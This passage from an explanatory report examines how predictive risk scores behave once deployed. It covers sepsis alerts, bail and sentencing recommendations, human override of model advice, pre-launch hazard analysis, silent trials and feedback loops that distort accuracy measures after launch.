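| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
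| Only scores from before that point and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

Earlier scores are based on less information, so some of this decline would probably occur with any model. But an AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, and a warning is most useful before clinicians have begun to act.

### What the alerts mean for a ward

The 18% figure is the share of patients who triggered at least one alert during their whole stay, so a ward cannot use it to work out its daily load. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 9% of inpatients triggered an alert each day before the COVID-19 pandemic, counting no more than one alert per patient per day.

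At Michigan, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert is most likely to help. For a full ward of 30 beds, and assuming that each alert takes ten minutes to check:

- Alerts per day: 30 × 0.09 = 2.7
- Time spent checking: 2.7 × 10 = 27 minutes a day
- Alerts per late-treated patient found: 6,971 / 183 ≈ 38
- Days between such patients: 38 / 2.7 ≈ 14

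The nurses would spend about six hours over two weeks finding one such patient. It would probably take longer than two weeks, because the daily count includes repeat alerts for the same patient. A nurse who has found nothing in the last 30 alerts may well check the next one less carefully. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier alert, based on simple rules, that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it.

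Three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the daily alert rate had risen to 21%. At that rate, the same ward would have had more than six alerts a day, which would have taken over an hour to check. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The extra alerts weren't necessarily false, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but a ward may not have time to check even accurate alerts.

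### What Epic changed

Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

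These changes appear to have helped. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

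The number of alerts remains a problem. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. One patient can account for many of these, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the figure counts every score above the threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, but when Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later alert when sepsis was close. Tuning the model to local data, which their hospitals had not done, might have improved both figures.

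The evaluation may also contain a feedback loop. The Sepsis-3 label requires a clinician to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the label that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model's launch, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model, so this comparison does not measure how having alerts, rather than none, affects the label.

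Evidence that the alerts speed up treatment is mixed. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that found patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The Hospitalist reports another study, partly funded by a company that makes sepsis tests, in which the model made little difference to how long emergency patients waited for antibiotics.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has used formulas to score defendants since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed explains that under the version introduced in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, though judges could still refuse.

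In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson tracked bail decisions before and after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise in releases of all kinds at 4 points, presumably a smaller figure because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail could have afforded it. They would have expected a rise of 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the gap between 4 and 37 points is so large that there is little doubt judges often disregarded the recommendations.

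Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. Judges were already receiving risk scores when a reform in June 2011 added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants only. Albright compared the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The recommendation increased decisions not to set money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Albright attributes this to judges getting less of the blame for a released defendant's crime if they followed official advice. The reform may also have led some judges to read scores they had previously ignored. In either case, an organisation that adds a recommended action to a score should treat the addition as a new intervention. Albright's data end in 2013, so they don't show how long the effect lasted.

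White defendants benefited more from the recommendation than Black defendants with the same score. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. An invented example with two judges, whose defendants all have the same score, shows how this produces a gap:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Share released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 100 | 900 | 80% |
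| Judge 2 | 500 | 500 | 40% |

Each judge treats both groups equally, but overall 47% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants avoid money bail. Someone who finds such a gap in real records should compare the two groups within each judge's cases. If the gap disappears, reviewing individual decisions for prejudice will not close it, and the court needs to find out why the second judge rejects the advice so often.

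### Sentencing scores in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for low-risk nonviolent offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave the alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

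Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for offenders who were eligible for scoring with changes for those who weren't. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges were more lenient with people who had low scores and harsher with people who had high ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

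Part of the explanation is that the judges' aims differed from the formula's purpose. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a question for the statement of purpose, because a more accurate model would not settle it.

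The state intended the sex-offender score to lengthen sentences, and the score could only authorise longer ones, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from criticism. They found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

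### When the score is wrong

Overriding a score is useful if staff can tell when it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could test this at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because a technical fault had caused errors in some of the inputs to the county's screening tool, so call workers sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

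The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the allegations and could look up the family's history. This evidence from real decisions is encouraging, but it does not show that they caught most of the errors or that they were right whenever they disagreed with the tool.

A 2023 laboratory experiment by Dratsch and others was less reassuring. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists could see the whole image, so access to independent evidence was not enough to protect them from wrong suggestions. They may have trusted an unfamiliar system more than Allegheny's workers trusted a tool they used every day.

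Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which may make errors harder to spot. Qazi and others (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

Korom, Kiptinness and others (2025) found a benefit in a study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, run by the clinics' operator with OpenAI. Clinicians with a language model that checked their notes for possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had to encourage staff to use the tool. The results may differ from those in Pakistan because the Nairobi clinicians recorded their own view before the model commented on it. The advice in Pakistan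 was also wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so that experiment measures how doctors handle errors, not the overall effect of the advice.

### Keeping a log of scores and decisions

An organisation can find out how its own staff behave by keeping a log. The hospital whose nurses phone high-risk patients after discharge could do it as follows:

1. Save each score exactly as the nurse saw it, with the time, the inputs and the version of the model. A score recalculated later may hide a fault like Allegheny's.
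2. Record whether the nurse opened the score.
3. In a random sample of cases, ask the nurse for a provisional decision before showing the score. Changes between the provisional and final decisions reveal its influence. Agreement alone does not, because the nurse and the model may have reached the same view separately.
4. Record the final decision and, separately, whether the call took place.
5. Ask for a reason for every override and for a random share of the decisions that follow the score. If only overrides require an explanation, following the score becomes the easy option.
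6. Add the patient's outcome later.

Several patterns in the log deserve a closer look:

| Pattern | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are the same with and without the score | Staff ignore it, or it tells them nothing new | Whether they open it, and what they say about it |
| Staff follow nearly every score, including those later found to be faulty | Automation bias | Provisional decisions, and training exercises with planted errors |
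| Responses get faster and less frequent each month | Alert fatigue | Alerts per shift, and the share that led to useful action |
| Staff override scores more often for one group | Prejudice, relevant unrecorded facts, or differences between staff | The same comparison within each member of staff's cases |
| Most overrides have the first reason on the list | Staff are clicking through the form | A sample of cases, discussed with the people who decided them |

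Managers should be careful about using the log to judge individuals. If they penalise a nurse for every override that turns out badly but never for following a bad score, the nurse's safest choice is to follow the score, and the log would then show high compliance. The log also cannot show whether the scores improve outcomes. That requires a comparison with similar cases handled without them, as in the randomised trial of pretrial scores in Dane County, Wisconsin.

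### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Organisations often respond to worries about a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. Albright notes that the maker of the American health-cost algorithm answered its critics this way, describing the score as only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. The Kentucky results give good reason to doubt this answer, because the recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they had plenty of other information.

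Whether human review improves accuracy depends on which advice people override. For a yes-or-no decision, let *w* be the share of cases in which the model's advice is wrong. Let *o*₁ be the share of wrong advice that staff override and *o*₂ the share of right advice that they override. Staff make fewer mistakes than the model alone only if

*w* × *o*₁ > (1 − *w*) × *o*₂

Suppose the advice is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Two teams each follow it 900 times:

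| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
| Team A | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 820 |
| Team B | 55 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 910 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but Team A makes the system worse and Team B makes it slightly better. When advice is wrong 10% of the time, staff improve on it only if they override wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they override right advice. If the advice were wrong only 2% of the time, the rate would have to be more than 49 times as high. By the same calculation, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would have outperformed their simulated AI only if it had been wrong in more than about 28% of cases.

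This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer who adds a few small errors may still be worth having if the reviewer prevents one disastrous decision, or if the person affected needs someone who can hear an appeal. Staff are more likely to protect people in these ways if they have information the model lacks, enough time to use it, and permission to disagree with the score.

Staff can also review only the cases that reach them. A nurse can dismiss a false sepsis alert, but nurses received no alert for the 1,709 cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan. Hospitals that use such a model still need staff to look for sepsis in patients it has not flagged.

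## Looking for failures before launch

The University of Michigan learned from nurses' complaints that its sepsis model produced too many alerts. An organisation can find some problems of this kind earlier by analysing the planned system on paper, simulating its effects over time, and running the finished model without showing anyone the scores. This order is sensible because a paper analysis needs no software and its findings can still change the design.

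### Scoring each possible failure

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. The team lists what each part of the system has to do, then asks how that part could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause it and how anyone would notice. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. A hospital planning a sepsis alert might write:

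| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results reach the model six hours late | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| The screen shows an outdated ward name | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| The paging system goes down | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The late blood results belong at the top, since staff would see a normal-looking score and have no reason to doubt it. But the outdated ward name outranks a failure that could kill someone, so the team should review every severe failure whatever its total. The likelihood scores may also be guesses. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess machine learning systems at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). One said that for some harms, nobody knows whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

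### Tracing unsafe actions in a sepsis alert

FMEA covers failures of individual parts, but a system can also do harm when every part works as designed. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find harm that could arise from the way people, software and organisations direct one another.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an alert that a Dutch hospital was developing for sepsis in very premature babies. Early diagnosis is difficult because the symptoms resemble those of other conditions and blood cultures often reveal the infection late. Giving antibiotics on suspicion has side effects of its own. The analysis has four steps:

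1. **Losses.** The analysts list what the people involved could lose. Here the losses were a baby's life or health, staff time, the reputation of the doctors and hospital, privacy, and quality of care. They then list hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a doctor diagnosing sepsis too late.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who directs whom and what information comes back. The doctor orders tests from the laboratory and treats the baby, while the alert informs the doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, the alert moves above the doctor in the diagram.
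3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, or to take it at the wrong time. For continuous actions, such as pumping insulin, they also ask what happens if the action stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. **Causal scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step produced twelve unsafe control actions, which fall into a simple grid:

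| Action | Omitted when needed | Taken when not needed | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alerts the doctor | A baby at high risk gets no alert | False alarms, or so many alerts that doctors ignore them | The alert comes late |
| The doctor orders a blood culture | A baby with sepsis gets no test | A healthy baby gets a test | The test is too early or too late |
| The doctor diagnoses and prescribes | A baby with sepsis gets no treatment | The doctor misreads the score and gives antibiotics | Treatment is too early or too late |

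In one scenario, a baby has sepsis but the system gives no alert, so the doctor assumes that the risk is low and orders no test. An accuracy test would count this baby as a missed case, but it could not show that the lack of an alert had reassured a doctor who would otherwise have tested the baby. The hospital could keep its existing checks for babies without an alert and make a missing score look different from a low one.

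Rismani and colleagues also listed a hazard in the training data: features that exist only because a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's original model. Critics had already exposed this problem at Epic, so the listing does not prove that STPA would have predicted it. But an analyst could have asked about such features before Epic's launch without seeing any patient data.

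The analysts relied mainly on a published article and conversations with two of the developers, and they left nurses and parents out of the diagram for simplicity. A hospital doing its own analysis should include both, because a nurse may be the first person to see the alert.

### What hazard analysis costs and misses

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA and STPA on software that generates images from written descriptions. They examined three stages, from preparing the training data to an artist's use of the finished product. They identified 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

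Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which originate in marginalised communities. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical risks might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. FMEA had broken the work into filtering steps, so it did not cover communication between the teams.

Each method took the lead analyst 10 to 12 hours per stage, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses. This excludes the workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators that supplied the information. The analyses were partial demonstrations, so complete ones would take longer.

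The 30 practitioners mostly welcomed the structure that the two methods offered, although they had heard only a five-minute introduction to each. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about users, and some worried that STPA's arrows would misrepresent social relationships. Many expected their companies to resist the methods because product teams are rewarded for launches. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a technology is good for society. For example, either could make gender-classification software slightly safer without addressing the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

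### Drawing loops with the people affected

STPA's diagram shows who directs whom at a given moment. A causal loop diagram is better suited to effects that build up over months. Its arrows connect quantities, with a plus sign if an increase in one raises the next and a minus sign if it lowers the next. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies a change, and a loop with an odd number dampens it. Two loops might develop around a sepsis alert:

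- More alerts → (−) attention to each alert → (−) missed cases → (+) pressure to lower the threshold → (+) more alerts
- More alerts → (+) complaints from nurses → (+) a higher threshold → (−) fewer alerts

The first loop amplifies changes and the second dampens them. The diagram can't show which effect will be stronger, but it does show that the hospital should track missed cases as well as complaints.

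Martin and others proposed in 2020 that developers draw such diagrams with the people a system will affect, who may understand the system differently. A parent might point out that families start to question blood tests after several needless ones. Participants can also be wrong about a connection, so the team should treat each arrow as a hypothesis.

A checklist can help a group that doesn't know where to begin. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, collected 24 weaknesses from research on machine learning and system safety and grouped them into eight dimensions. The questions in this table apply them to the sepsis alert:

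| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Misspecification | Do doctors, nurses and parents agree on what the alert is for? |
| Bias and error | For which babies is the model wrong most often? |
| Interpretation | Do doctors read silence as good news? |
| Performative behaviour | Will the alert change which tests doctors order? |
| Adaptation | Might staff use the score for another purpose, such as planning discharges? |
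| Dynamic change | What happens when the hospital buys new monitors? |
| Downstream impact | Who else will receive the score? |
| Accountability | Who has the authority to switch the alert off? |

Dobbe and Wolters checked the dimensions in interviews about two uses of machine learning at banks, financial crime detection and email marketing. They did not test whether organisations that use the list have fewer failures. They also warn that companies increasingly release new versions of a model automatically once it passes technical tests. Staff may need to read a new version's scores differently even if it passes those tests, so the organisation should return to its hazard analysis whenever the model changes.

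### Simulating a lender's decisions

A simulation puts numbers on the arrows. It needs a population, a decision rule, a response and a plan for retraining. For a lender, these might be:

- **Population:** 4,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 60% have a 90% chance of repaying, compared with 20% in group B. Everyone else has a 50% chance.
- **Decision rule:** The lender gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so it approves people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.
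- **Response:** Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score, and defaulting removes 100.
- **Retraining:** After each round, the lender refits its model to the loans it has made.

If a borrower's chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change in their score is 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*). A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying therefore gains 35 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 25. In the first round, the lender approves 200 people in group B, and the average score across the whole group rises by 7 points.

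Now suppose a fairness rule requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The most profitable share is 60%, because the extra loans to group A earn more than the extra loans to group B lose. The lender approves another 400 people in group B, each with a 50% chance of repaying. The group's average score now falls by 3 points: (200 × 35 − 400 × 25) / 1,000 = −3.

In 2018, Lydia Liu and others showed that fairness rules can harm people by lowering their later credit scores, even where a lender pursuing only profit would not. They called this delayed impact because the harm appears after the lending decision. A check on the day of the decision would show only equal approval rates.

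The result depends on how many points a default costs:

| Points lost for a default | Average change in group B without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +8.2 | +10.2 |
| 70 | +7.6 | +3.6 |
| 100 | +7.0 | −3.0 |

The rule helps group B's average score if a default lowers a borrower's score by less than 50 points. Between 50 and about 86 points, the average still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule. Above about 86 points, the average falls. An assessor should report these thresholds because a lender can compare them with real credit records.

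A single round can also mislead. Suppose the 400 extra borrowers are 200 people who repay 90% of the time and 200 who repay 10% of the time, and the lender can't tell them apart. Half of the 400 still repay, so the first round looks the same. But 180 of the 200 who repay are reliable borrowers, so someone in this group has an 82% chance of repaying again. The lender would now approve them without any fairness rule. If all 400 had a 50% chance of repaying, the lender would have learned nothing from their repayments.

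D'Amour and others (2020) simulated lending over many rounds and concluded that analysing a single round gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. Pagan and colleagues note that fairness measures that work at first often do less well after repeated decisions, and sometimes widen the gap between groups.

### When a simulation returns its assumptions

The lending example assumes a 100-point penalty, and the 3-point fall follows from that assumption by arithmetic, so the example doesn't show that fairness rules lower anyone's score in reality. The 20% increase in discovered crime in the Oakland policing simulation was also an assumption. Pagan and colleagues criticise the field for building simulations on ad hoc models, which makes it hard to compare their assumptions or to tell what drives a feedback loop.

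Their five types of loop help show what a simulation omits. The lending example includes changes to credit scores and, if the model is retrained, the lender's selection of its own training data. It omits refused applicants who stop applying and high interest rates that cause defaults. It also treats a lower score as only a change in the record, although a default may leave someone with debts that make the next loan harder to repay.

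Several checks can separate a finding from an assumption:

- Run the simulation with the response switched off. Any effect that remains does not come from the loop.
- Estimate each response separately. The lender can look up how far scores fell after past defaults, and whether people who repaid a first loan were more likely to repay a second.
- Start the simulation two years in the past and compare its approvals, defaults and scores with what happened next, using no data from those two years to tune it.

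A good match in the last check is encouraging but not conclusive, because the uniform and mixed versions of the 400 borrowers predict the same defaults in the first round. Only second loans would distinguish them.

Even careful measurement can leave large errors. The researchers in Kenya overestimated the damage from gaming despite their experiments, but they chose a better scoring rule. A simulation can therefore help compare options even when its forecasts are poor. The lending example would fit in a spreadsheet, but most of the work in a serious simulation is measuring how people respond.

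### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the organisation runs the finished model on live cases and hides its output from the people who make the decisions. It then compares the predictions with what happened. This is particularly valuable for a vendor's model. Liu and colleagues warn that vendors usually develop their models on different populations and that buyers often can't rely on the published performance.

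*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for babies with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial in Toronto from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50 and it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

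The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. Because the team had used these cases to repair the model, it needed new cases for testing. In a second silent trial, with 711 kidney scans from 202 patients, the AUC was about 0.91.

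At the chosen threshold, the repaired model caught at least 97% of the obstructed kidneys, but only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged was obstructed. It caught all six obstructed kidneys scanned in girls. With so few cases, the true detection rate for girls could be as low as 54%, so this is weak evidence that the model is safe for them.

Silent trials can reveal other faults that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside electronic health records, mentions broken data connections and patient groups that nobody could have selected in real time. For example, developers might have excluded patients who died within a day of admission, but the live model has to score those patients too. A hospital can also use the trial to count how many alerts the model would send per shift. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) reports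 that Duke University's innovation team estimates this workload from old records before a model enters silent mode.

The main drawback of a silent evaluation is the time it takes. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers hospital systems that predict when patients will deteriorate, and reports silent evaluations lasting from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. The rarer the outcome, the longer the evaluation needs to be. A hospital that wants to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 6 percentage points needs roughly 100 patients with the outcome. If 500 patients arrive each month and 5% of them have the outcome, the evaluation will take four months.

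Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a six-month silent trial in 2024, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026). A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes month by month. Monthly results are useful because a single average can hide the fact that a model is getting worse.

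### Why silence hides the response

A silent trial measures a model's accuracy while the organisation still works the old way. Staff don't see the scores, so they can't ignore, misread or follow them, and no patient's care changes. The hospital's readmission model would have passed a silent trial, because its predictions became wrong only when the nurses started making calls.

The kidney model could have the opposite problem. A child counts as having an obstruction if they eventually had surgery. During the trial, surgeons decided without the model. After launch, a surgeon might operate on a borderline case because of a high score, and the prediction would then count as correct.

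Kwong and colleagues also consulted clinicians, who thought the model would help them, and surveyed families. The survey showed that patients didn't know how the model would be used in their care. These answers help in designing the screen and the explanation, but they don't show what a surgeon will do with a score of 70%. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using silent trials to study a model's behaviour safely before running an expensive randomised trial to measure its effect on patients.

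### Whether the predictions come true

The kidney study is good evidence that a silent trial can catch a serious failure that an ordinary test missed. It is much less clear whether silent trials improve outcomes. In the review of deterioration models, 75% of the groups that reported lower hospital mortality had run silent trials, but so had 71% of all groups. Every group that reported lower mortality had run a small-scale clinical trial, compared with half of all groups. The numbers are small, and teams that run trials may be better organised in other ways.

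Silent trials are also hard to compare with one another. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and others, which found that researchers use different terms for them, report them differently and have no formal guidance. The review also found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Without such evidence, nobody can compare the failures a team predicted with those that occurred.

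The evidence for hazard analysis is weaker still. Rismani and colleagues checked their lists against published concerns about image generators, which shows that the methods can recover known problems. They acknowledge that predictions of future failures are hard to validate. None of their three studies followed a system after launch to see which failures occurred.

In an impact assessment, an organisation describes a planned system, identifies the people it might harm and explains how it will reduce the harm. Some of the 30 practitioners used these assessments to map possible harms, but participants said they had no rigorous way to find social harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. A company that depends on such reports can't tell how well its assessments worked.

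An organisation could begin to test how well it predicts failures by dating its list of predictions and comparing it with a log of incidents a year later. The share of predictions that came true would be hard to interpret, because a team that predicts a failure may also prevent it. The share of incidents that nobody predicted is more informative. If eight of ten incidents were missing from the list, the organisation should change how it draws up the next one, perhaps by asking the people who reported those eight to contribute.

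## Measuring effects and accuracy after launch

Once staff can see the scores, an organisation has to measure both how accurately the model predicts and how the system affects people. These can move in opposite directions, so a team that monitors only accuracy may switch off a system that prevents harm or keep one that causes it.

### When a successful warning looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 1,000 hospital patients a year who each have a 30% risk of kidney failure. The hospital treats everyone with a score above 20%, and treatment halves the risk. An analyst who compares scores with outcomes each year, and retrains the model on that year's records, will see this:

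| Year | Score | Treatment | Cases of kidney failure | Result of the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 | The model predicted twice as many cases as occurred |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 | The model predicted half as many cases as occurred |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 | The model predicted twice as many cases as occurred |

The scores alternate as the readmission scores did, and each year without treatment brings 150 more cases of kidney failure.

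The retrained model stops flagging these patients only if doctors act on enough of the warnings. If they treat a share *t* of the flagged patients, the recorded risk is 30% × (1 − *t*/2), which falls below 20% only when *t* is more than two-thirds. If doctors act on half of the warnings, the recorded risk is 22.5% and the model still flags these patients, but it stops doing so if they act on nearly all of them. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warn that the most effective models will appear to degrade fastest.

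Good care can distort a model's training data even before launch. In 2015, Caruana and others described a model trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Hospitals had been giving the asthma patients more intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model's risk scores to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made these patients' scores low.

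*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) suggests estimating a "retraining effect" before releasing a new version. This is the average outcome with the new version minus the average outcome with the current one. For the kidney patients, the new version raises the rate of kidney failure from 15% to 30%, a retraining effect of 15 percentage points, even though it fits the latest records better.

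### When a harmful model looks better

Suppose a cancer centre treats two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 50% of the first group and 40% of the second die within six months. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the centre reserves it for patients with better prospects and stops treating the first group. That group's death rate rises to 60%.

| | Deaths in first group | Deaths in second group | Total deaths | AUC |
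|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups treated | 50 | 40 | 90 | ½ + ½(50/90 − 50/110) ≈ 0.55 |
| Only the second group treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | ½ + ½(60/100 − 40/100) = 0.60 |

The model ranks patients better even though ten more people die, because the gap between the groups has widened. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a medically plausible version. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a centre that used a model of six-month survival to allocate radiotherapy would favour patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre would be treating the wrong patients. The example is hypothetical, although doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating people with small-cell lung cancer.

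A rising AUC can therefore mean harm or benefit. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which it is for a simple case with two groups of patients, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and no change in the mix of patients:

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
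| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row and the kidney patients in the last. Few real hospitals fit any row exactly, because doctors were already treating some patients and the mix of patients changes from year to year. The table is most useful as a warning against interpreting the AUC without knowing who used to get treatment.

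Checking calibration would have revealed the change at the cancer centre, since the model predicted a 50% death rate and the actual rate was 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, using it changed no group's outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment made no difference to outcomes. Such a model can still be useful for decisions, although they call it useless. If it helps doctors stop an ineffective treatment, it can spare patients the side effects without changing how many survive.

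An analyst can also use the original model to forecast what would have happened under the old policy. At the cancer centre, it predicts 90 deaths, but 100 occur. The excess is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because sicker patients would produce the same figures. Recalibrating the model to predict 60% would remove the discrepancy without preventing the extra deaths.

### What simulations of retraining have found

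Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulated doctors switched to palliative care and the patient died, so the false alarm entered the next training set as a correct prediction. A model retrained every year did better than one left unchanged since 1997 when this feedback was absent, but worse when it was present.

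The AUC did not reliably reflect the harm to patients. In one run, it stayed steady while the model wrongly flagged a growing share of the patients who would have survived with treatment. After each update, the simulation reset the threshold so that the model flagged 20% of the recorded survivors. Patients who had died because of false alarms were not counted among those survivors, and the remaining survivors had lower scores. Flagging 20% of them therefore required a lower threshold, which produced more false alarms.

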